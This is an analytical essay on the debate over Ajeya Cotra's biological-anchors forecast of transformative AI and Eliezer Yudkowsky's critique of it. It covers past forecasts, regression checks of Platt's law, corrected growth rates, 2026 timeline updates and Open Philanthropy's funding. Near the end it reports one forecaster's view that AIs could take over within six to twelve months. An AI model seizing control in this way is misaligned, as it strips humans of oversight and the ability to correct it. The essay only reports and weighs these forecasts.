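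Several readers did the exercise in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. Adele Lopez answered that a probability distribution already includes the chance of being wrong, so it shouldn't move without new evidence. Rafael Harth added that someone who discovers a mistake in their model should go back towards what they believed before they had the model. That earlier belief may not have been more spread out or favoured a later date. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, similarly argued that correcting an error takes you back to your priors, which should favour simple hypotheses rather than an even spread.

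Another commenter, TekhneMakre, pointed out that there is more than one way to spread probability evenly. If AI will arrive between 1 and 1,000 years from now, spreading the probability evenly over the years gives a median of about 500 years, while spreading it evenly over powers of ten gives about 32. Somebody else observed that a forecast can become earlier and more spread out at once. If a forecaster gives the next four decades 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%, moving 15 points from the third decade to the first raises the entropy and makes the median three years earlier. So Yudkowsky can't tell from uncertainty alone whether to make a forecast earlier or later.

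Humbali would have a better case if he argued that Cotra's report contains evidence about the date, but then he would have to defend the report. Instead, he calls Moravec's figure the base rate in the 1988 scene, switches to a different figure in the 2006 scene, and settles on Cotra's by 2020. When Yudkowsky asks whether he should also shift towards the opinion of the average person on Earth, Humbali says no, only towards Humbali and the people he spends time with.

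Karnofsky partly agrees. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* he writes that if you expect AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology, Cotra's report gives you no positive argument to change your mind. He moves his own dates later, as Humbali wanted, because of the burden of proof, but he presents this as a judgement, not a consequence of probability theory. A commenter replied that the burden falls the other way when the question is whether to prepare, since people who expect AI to be a generation away find it easy to put off preparing.

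Yudkowsky also moves his own dates a little later because he has noticed that things take longer than he expects. This is an ordinary outside view, based on his own record of expecting things too early.

### Was anybody arguing like this?

At the end of the dialogue, OpenPhil asks whether Yudkowsky is claiming that they argue like Humbali. He replies "Good heavens, no!" and says the organisation has mostly kept to the substance. He says he had in mind one effective altruist he met recently, who seemed offended that he wasn't shifting towards their estimate.

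Readers still complained about Humbali. Kaj Sotala thought the essay's conclusion would look much weaker without this deliberately stupid character, and Matthew Barnett also felt that Yudkowsky was attacking a straw man. The disclaimer clears Open Philanthropy of the charge, but it comes at the very end, after Humbali has defended biological estimates throughout the essay.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Aryeh Englander argues for modesty better than Humbali does in the essay itself. He described a half-formed reaction that he didn't fully endorse, which was that so many careful people were unlikely to have made such basic mistakes, and perhaps Yudkowsky was misrepresenting them. Eli Tyre told him to think about the arguments themselves. Englander asked why he should expect to judge them more accurately than the people already disagreeing about them, who had read everything he had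 and more. And if Yudkowsky has reasons he can't put into words, a reader can only estimate how likely they are to be good. This is close to Lewis's case for modesty, and the 50,000-year example doesn't affect it, because Englander is asking whom to trust rather than deriving a date from doubt.

### Moravec, Kurzweil and a teenager

Yudkowsky's subtitle calls biological forecasting "The Trick That Never Works", and he stages the essay as a series of failures. Moravec started from the retina, the part of the brain whose computations people understood best, and estimated that the whole brain does 10¹³ operations per second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by about 2010, and one did in 2008. The inventor Ray Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶, two thousand times higher, and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. In about 2006 somebody on the internet added up the computation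 done by all the brains in evolutionary history, got roughly 10⁴³ operations, and concluded that AI wasn't coming any time soon. (Yudkowsky says he has forgotten the exact figure.)

The teenager is Yudkowsky. In 1999 he wrote that the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to far surpass humans was 2020, and that a war would be fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He also owned a T-shirt he had spray-painted with "Singularity 2005". He includes the forecast because Luke Muehlhauser, who read a draft, thought he should, but he declines to argue from it because, he says, getting something wrong doesn't entitle a person to conclude that nobody else can do better.

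The list shrinks when you check what had actually failed by 2021.

| Forecast | Quantity taken from biology | Date | Failed by 2021? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | One brain, 10¹³ operations per second | 2010, as Yudkowsky reads him | Disputed |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Not stated | 2020 | Yes |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | One brain, 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second | 2023, for the hardware | Not yet due |
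| Anonymous, about 2006 | All of evolution, about 10⁴³ operations | Not "any time soon" | No date to miss |

The entry for Moravec matters most, since Yudkowsky returns to him throughout. Several commenters thought Yudkowsky had Moravec's forecast wrong. The pseudonymous writer gwern said Moravec had predicted only that cheap hardware would reach human-level computing power in the 2020s, and had treated this as a precondition for AI, after which research would still need time. Christiano quoted what he took to be the source of the 2010 date, a passage in which Moravec expects a $10 million supercomputer to have the necessary computing power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to have it by 2030. Christiano read the prediction for AI itself as somewhere between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, skimmed Moravec's book *Mind Children* and found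 predictions of human-equivalent computing power on a personal computer in 40 years, which means 2028, and of machines that surpass people in every important way within 50.

Shulman also thought the dialogue caricatured Moravec somewhat. He said AI was years behind Moravec's forecasts, partly because the price of computing was falling more slowly than it used to. But he thought the forecasting methods were looking pretty good for such a hard problem, since AI was booming at around the amount of computation Moravec had pointed to.

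Yudkowsky replied that Moravec wrote about this in both 1988 and 1998, and may have moved his dates later after ten years made the first ones look less likely. That could explain a later date in the 1998 work, but not one in *Mind Children*, the 1988 book the essay discusses. In the passages Yudkowsky's critics found, Moravec expected a very expensive machine to first be fast enough in 2010. If he expected AI itself closer to 2030, his forecast hadn't failed when Yudkowsky wrote, and its date still hasn't arrived.

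### "Look at the reference class you're in"

Karnofsky sums up much of the essay this way in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, and he is happy to have Cotra's report classed with Moravec's forecast. He reads Moravec as predicting AI between 2010 and 2020, and he contrasts this with what he thinks most people would have said in 1988, that AI was nowhere close and not worth thinking about. He finds Moravec's forecast impressive for one made decades ahead about a technology nobody knows how to build. He adds that Yudkowsky should be more impressed than he himself is, because Yudkowsky expects AI earlier.

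This is somewhat circular, because Karnofsky is grading Moravec against his own median of about 2060, which he reached partly by reading Cotra. The grade is also generous. In 1988 Moravec predicted a wait of 22 to 32 years, and the wait will have been 72 years if AI arrives in 2060. If it arrives in 2035, the wait will have been only 47 years, and Moravec's forecast will look much better. Still, Karnofsky only needs to show that the earlier forecasts don't count against Cotra's, and a forecast that beat the common opinion of its day is a poor example of a trick that never works.

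Yudkowsky's other appeal to history is Platt's law, the writer Charles Platt's observation that people forecasting AI always put it thirty years ahead. In the abstract of a 1993 speech for NASA, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted that we would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". Yudkowsky suspects that Vinge chose the figure as a joke at his own expense, since he cites Platt's rule later in the speech. Vinge also said there that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which Yudkowsky treats as the serious estimate. Cotra's report, written in 2020 with a median of about 2050, fits the rule. When OpenPhil mentions the assumption about better algorithms, Yudkowsky remarks that he had been wondering which adjustable number let them hit thirty years so exactly.

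Barnett checked Platt's law against the research group AI Impacts' collection of past forecasts. He drew the law's line through the data and called the law "pretty much empirically validated", at least for something half in jest. Karnofsky looked at the same chart and disagreed, expecting a fitted trend to run later than thirty years. In the comments on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Barnett then ran an ordinary regression, which supported Karnofsky. But this method squares each error, so a forecast 200 years off the line counts a hundred times as much as one 20 years off. Barnett ran it again without any forecasts later than 2100, a cutoff he called "super arbitrary", and got a line that didn't look terrible for the law. The median forecast was 25 years ahead.

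The second regression is a weak test because it leaves out the forecasts that break the rule most badly. A median is a better summary because a few extreme forecasts barely move it. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, thought the data were half decent only from 1994 onwards and saw a median of about 35 years for that period. So forecasters tend to say "a few decades", though not thirty years in particular.

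It's less clear why that should count against Cotra. Suppose AI arrives in 2040. A person who said "thirty years" in 1990 was twenty years too early, one who said it in 2010 was exactly right, and one who said it in 2020 was ten years too late. Karnofsky makes the general argument that "a few decades" has been a good answer for the last few decades if his own view of the date is right, and even more so if Yudkowsky's is. He also notes that his own median was forty years away and that several people who had used Cotra's report had medians of fifteen years or less. This range answers the charge that her method always produces thirty, but not the suspicion that people adjust the inputs until the answer sounds reasonable to them.

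Kokotajlo considered Platt's law a big part of the disagreement because, if forecasters had typically said 10 years or 60, there would be less cause to think that a shared bias had steered Cotra's choices. Adam Shimi, who had written at length about Yudkowsky's way of reasoning, replied that you could delete the law from the essay without changing any of the arguments. In the essay, OpenPhil responds to the remark about adjustable numbers with a weary "Eliezer," so Shimi's description of it seems right.

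### Compared with what?

Christiano, who said he had only skimmed the essay, asked which other method had done better. He argued that anyone who says a way of forecasting has never worked should be ready to compare it with a rival, and that forecasts like Moravec's had held up relatively well. He thought Moravec's view was more reasonable than the ones Yudkowsky held ten years later. He said that if the essay had no track record behind it, its arguments about method might still be sound, but the title was "mostly misleading clickbait".

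Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that good forecasters often can't explain everything they do, and that it can be useful to say a method is bad without offering a better one. Christiano accepted this but stood by his complaint about the title. Habryka has a point, but so does Christiano, because the phrase "never works" is a claim about the method's track record.

Yudkowsky's rival policy is to expect no more than about two years' warning. He again appeals to history. People foresaw nuclear weapons and aeroplanes, he says, but two years before they arrived some still thought they were fifty years away, while others had predicted them decades too early. This may be good advice, but it doesn't produce a date, so nobody can score it against Moravec's forecast.

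OpenPhil still tries to score Yudkowsky's reasoning. It argues that in 1988 this reasoning would have led Moravec to expect engineers to find something that needed less computation than a brain, so he would have predicted AI before 2010. That would have been a worse forecast than the one he made. Yudkowsky grants that the criticism has some weight and that he did talk this way as a youth. He replies that people should have seen Moravec's estimate as almost entirely irrelevant to the date, so the right answer was "I don't know".

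None of this makes Yudkowsky inconsistent about base rates. He told Humbali that things must be "sufficiently similar" before one can supply a base rate for another, and that engineers building AI are too unlike evolution building a brain. Forecasts that start from the brain's computation and end at a year are much more alike. But his reference class is small. Laplace's rule, which starts from complete ignorance of the success rate, gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n straight failures. If all four of his cases count as failures, the rule gives Cotra's method about a 17% chance. If only his own forecast and Moravec's count, it gives 25%, and Moravec's is a doubtful case.

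Yudkowsky tells the anonymous forecaster of 2006 that earlier failures can justify "defeasible skepticism, but not invincible skepticism", meaning doubt that a good enough argument can overcome. He objects to the 10⁴³ figure because its author repeated Moravec's mistake of treating the amount of computation that biology used as a guide to how much engineers will need. This could be checked without waiting for AI. If computing power were the main obstacle, he tells Moravec, supercomputers should already be better at matching the vision and agility of spiders. The same objection underlies the 20-watt analogy and is the main support for "never works". It would apply to Cotra even if nobody had ever tried such a forecast before, and Karnofsky's defence of Moravec's record doesn't answer it.

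## How the forecast and the critique have fared

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median from about 2050 to 2040, as Alexander recalls in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), his retrospective on her report. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research before it can do all of that research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Even 2043 now feels late to Alexander.

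### One study of image classifiers

In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's model against Epoch AI's data for the years since 2020. Most of his criticisms also apply to Cotra's model. He found that effective compute, which is the computation available for training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. They were close on spending and the price of computation, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. They did not account for companies running each training job for longer. Their largest error was on algorithms, whose efficiency tripled every year when they had expected a gain of about 30%. With Epoch's figures, Davidson's model gives a forecast of 2030.

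Cotra took her rate mainly from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The 2019 network needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, and the computation required halved about every 16 months across all six. Cotra also had Christiano's reading of an older survey of six fields, which suggested a halving every 13 to 36 months.

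She then slowed the rate to one halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on improving image classification scores but couldn't do the same for transformative AI, because nobody had trained such a system. It might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She added that some readers would want to make the rate faster instead.

Alexander explains the error by saying that algorithms improve about ten times faster on some tasks than on others. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found the obvious efficiency gains, while the most advanced models still had a lot of room to improve.

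GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and Cotra's middle anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴. That leaves roughly twelve orders of magnitude to cross. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, the crossing takes

t = 12 / log₁₀ g

years. The two middle rows below change only the algorithmic part of the growth.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Davidson | 3.6-fold | 21.6 |
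| With the image study's rate, unadjusted | 4.7-fold | 18.0 |
| With algorithms tripling every year | 8.3-fold | 13.1 |
| Epoch AI's figures | 10.7-fold | 11.7 |

So Cotra's decision to slow the rate down cost her less than four years in this simple version. Most of the error was already in the study. Counting from 2020, the first row ends in 2041 and the last in 2031. (Her actual median was later than 2041 because she expected spending to hit a ceiling and gave weight to anchors above the middle one.)

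Yudkowsky had attacked this assumption in his 2006 backtest, where he found it absurd that fifteen years of better algorithms would bring only a factor of 50 in improvement. Tripling every year for fifteen years gives a factor of about 14 million. Epoch's figure comes from a later period, so it doesn't show how fast algorithms improved between 2006 and 2021, but it suggests he was right to find the rate far too slow. The blogger nostalgebraist also criticised Cotra's forecast for algorithms, pointing out that it depended on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research, who had two more years of data than Cotra, predicted faster progress. He also thought her model was overconfident because it used fixed halving times instead of ranges.

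### Good method or good luck

Alexander concludes that Cotra's method was sound but one parameter was wrong, and that a few smaller errors happened to point the same way. Progress since 2020 has come from more computation, and researchers can express the gains from better algorithms as a multiple of computation. Yudkowsky had expected a discovery that no such multiple could capture, and by early 2026 Alexander saw none. The nearest candidate was models that reason at length before they answer, which arrived around 2024, but he thinks this advance is too small to count. He still gives Yudkowsky credit for the conclusion, because AI could arrive before 2050 if either deep learning succeeded early or somebody found something better.

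A LessWrong user who replied was much less impressed. He accepts that multiplying guesses can give a decent estimate. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two, in random directions, the errors partly cancel and the typical result is off by a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7. But he says this fails when one of the guesses has no connection to what you want to estimate, and his example is the evolution anchor, with its count of tiny worms.

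Alexander had said that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date. The reply compares this to an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth, with the Second Coming at the bottom of the range and an alien landing at the top. A prime minister told that these two extremes cancel out would start to worry about the middle of the forecast.

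Alexander is right about the arithmetic, and the worms can't have moved the median much, but that doesn't show whether the middle anchor is any good. Crox could check the growth rates against data, but not the requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, because nobody has built transformative AI. The date of 2030 therefore combines a corrected growth rate with an untested requirement. When Alexander says that it matches the current mood, he is comparing a forecast with other forecasts, though he admits that the anchors may just have been lucky.

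Years before Crox, Kokotajlo had also got about 2030 from Cotra's spreadsheet by setting each parameter to the value he thought was right. He described this in the comments on Yudkowsky's December 2025 post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. He mainly objected that Cotra had set the computing requirement too high, whereas Crox corrected the growth rate. Anyone who accepts both corrections should get a date earlier than 2030, so their agreement does little to confirm that date. Yudkowsky asked why people don't admit that the intuition comes first, if the same method can give 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

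Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress wasn't quite the only parameter that failed. She also capped the total gain from better algorithms, at three orders of magnitude for the middle anchor. If algorithmic efficiency had tripled every year from 2020, it would have reached that cap in 6.3 years, in 2026. Correcting her rate therefore requires raising her cap as well.

The dispute over reasoning at run time is harder to settle. According to the LessWrong reply, GPT-5 took less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. The author concludes that much of the recent improvement came from letting models think for longer, and that this changed the scaling trend Cotra relied on. A commenter defended her, arguing that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training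 runs for long. A segment of *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a video from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, is titled "Inference scaling wasn't as big as believed". Cotra's formula has no term for the effect of longer reasoning, whatever its size, because she counted only training computation.

### What Cotra expects now

Cotra has since moved to METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In October 2025 she told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that she expected AI to surpass the best humans at every remote computer task in the early 2030s.

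The following January, Cotra made forecasts for 2026. METR rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert, and the best model could then do five-hour tasks about half the time. She guessed that the task length would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which METR put at about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March her forecasts already felt "much too conservative". She raised her guess for December to over 100 hours.

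Elsewhere on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra broke the automation of AI research into stages. She expected that within a couple of years, AI would be able to continue the research without people, even if badly. A couple of years after that, losing the AIs would slow research more than losing the humans would. Within another year, human involvement would only slow it down. The stages add up to about five years.

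On 6 November 2026 she described evidence that it could be much less. METR had found that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast in the year to October as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason progress was still that fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be multiplying the researchers' labour. Capabilities depend on both training computation and algorithms, so if computation grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computation for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so AI must be multiplying labour by four to nine. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she ends up at about ten. Anthropic's staff put the figure at twelve.

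She writes that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Outsiders can't check the starting point well, because the public version of METR's report leaves out most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of anything from 1.3 to 3. They run a forecasting group with Kokotajlo, and all of them now expect an AI in 2027 that can replace a company's human researchers. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had assigned a probability of less than 4% to an acceleration as large as the one they infer from METR's figures.

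Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also shifted strongly towards earlier dates. Christiano went further. He thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. But the researcher Ege Erdil's median estimate for full automation is still 2040, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

### Yudkowsky's turn

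Yudkowsky's technical guesses have not done well. He suspected that scaled-up GPT designs would level off near what GPT-4 would do, but models have since gone far beyond GPT-4. He can reply that the newer models also learned to reason at length, so they aren't simply larger GPTs, and nobody has run the experiment with scale alone. His defense is weaker on mixture-of-experts, a design in which a network uses only some of its parts for each piece of text. He didn't expect it to matter, but it has become common in large models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion at a time. Cotra's term for algorithmic progress was supposed to cover this kind of saving in computation.

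Yudkowsky won't name a median year, so the only recent dates to score him on come from a bet and a tweet, both half-serious. In 2017 he bet the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, he tweeted about whether a child conceived then had a fair chance of living to start kindergarten, in about September 2028.

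A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* argued that Yudkowsky's joking remarks about timelines should count as forecasts, since nobody should be judged more leniently for making jokes instead of writing long reports. The commenter read the remarks as a median between 2028 and 2030 for AI that could kill everyone and run the economy by itself, and guessed that Cotra's 2020 median for such AI would have been about 2056. By this comparison, Yudkowsky did better than Cotra if such AI arrives before 2037, and worse if it arrives later. The commenter gave 55% to the earlier outcome and so considered Yudkowsky very slightly ahead.

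The cutoff of 2037 needs some justification, because the midpoint between 2029 and 2056 is 2042 or 2043. It makes more sense if you judge errors in proportion to the wait. From 2020, the two waits are 9 and 36 years, and the proportional midpoint is 2038, because 18 years is twice the first wait and half the second.

Yudkowsky replied that you can do better by saying "I don't know" than by saying a lot of wrong things. He summarised his long answer to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false", with the concession that, if she insisted on a direction for her error, her dates were too late. The commenter objected that Yudkowsky had pushed back hard against 2050 and hardly at all against people who predicted 2027, and that he was calling those who had believed in 2050 fools, which would be unfair if AI came after 2037. The complaint is reasonable, because in the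 2021 essay Yudkowsky does say "I don't know", but he also says that 2050 is predictably too late, and he now takes credit for that second claim.

At the end of 2026, AI can do software work that would take a person days and seems to be speeding up its own development, but people still direct the research and nothing on the scale of the industrial revolution has happened. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, Yudkowsky's critique will have held up much better than Cotra's old forecast. If Erdil's median is right, Cotra's forecast is slightly more likely than not to hold up better.

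### Who acted on the thirty years

Yudkowsky believed that Open Philanthropy had based its funding decisions on a median timeline of thirty years or more and a risk of AI catastrophe of 10% or less. He wrote the December 2025 post to test this belief before repeating it in public. He recalled staff telling him in person that applicants should expect decisions based on roughly those views. He asked for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines or greater fears had controlled substantial funds before ChatGPT, and said that staff being free to disagree in conversation would not count.

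Nor would statements that AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared these to the words of a man in an expensive suit on a ship that has hit an iceberg. While somebody shouts for the passengers to get to the lifeboats and a few start to listen, the man announces that his own analysis does suggest a 10% chance of the ship taking on enough water to sink as early as next week.

A commenter who had worked at a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy agreed that thirty years and 10% fairly described its views in about 2020. But they didn't think these views had made much difference to technical grants, because people nearly always prefer to act on the possibility that AI comes soon. Suppose a funder gives early AI a 20% chance and thinks its money does ten times as much good in that case. Early AI then accounts for 0.2 × 10 = 2 units of expected benefit and late AI for 0.8, so the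 funder should mostly plan for early AI even though it thinks early AI is unlikely.

Another commenter cited a 2016 statement in which Karnofsky put the chance of artificial general intelligence within twenty years above 10% and wrote that without this belief he would not have given AI such high priority. The commenter thought the ship analogy failed because the man in the suit had also been one of the main people preparing for the ship to sink quickly.

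Karnofsky's statement is good evidence that long median timelines didn't decide how much Open Philanthropy spent on AI risk, but weaker evidence about which projects got the money. Yudkowsky answered that a funder who tells researchers that AI is probably far off and won't kill everyone will tend to get papers that do more harm than good, partly because researchers know what their funder wants to hear. He gave no examples. The first commenter remembered an Open Philanthropy employee refusing to share an opinion so that grantees wouldn't adapt to it.

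The charge about publicity has more support. One commenter described a confidential talk in 2018 at which people close to the foundation took short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy because they feared drawing others into building AI. Another said that Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI between $0.5 million and $1.5 million and chose the lowest figure because of the signal it would send. If these recollections are accurate, the foundation's public position was more conservative than the private views of some of its advisers, which supports Yudkowsky's claim about what it promoted but weakens his claim about what its people believed.

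He had also accused effective altruists in Oxford of the same mistake. When he posted the question on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter shared the results of a 2017 exercise in which eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute drew their forecasts. Their medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the middle one was 2034.

The commenter who had defended the grants also defended Bio Anchors, as the worst way to predict timelines "except all those other approaches". In the commenter's view, its dates were too late mainly because Cotra had ignored AI's contribution to AI research, which Davidson then added. Crox's figures don't fit that explanation very well, because even before AI was contributing much, effective compute was growing much faster than Cotra assumed.

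Another person asked whether it's a mistake to invest heavily in an argument that is the best available but still "kind of crazy". They argued that crazy arguments for 2050 would exist whether AI was coming in 2030 or in 2100, so hearing one should barely change your mind. The defender replied that doing nothing is also a choice, and took back the word "crazy", at least in that sense. The defender was still bothered by the assumption that natural and artificial devices differ by about the same amount in every field, because its main support was Christiano's short comparison. The defender suggested repeating the comparison with the technology of 1950 and 2000 to see whether the gap was as uniform then.
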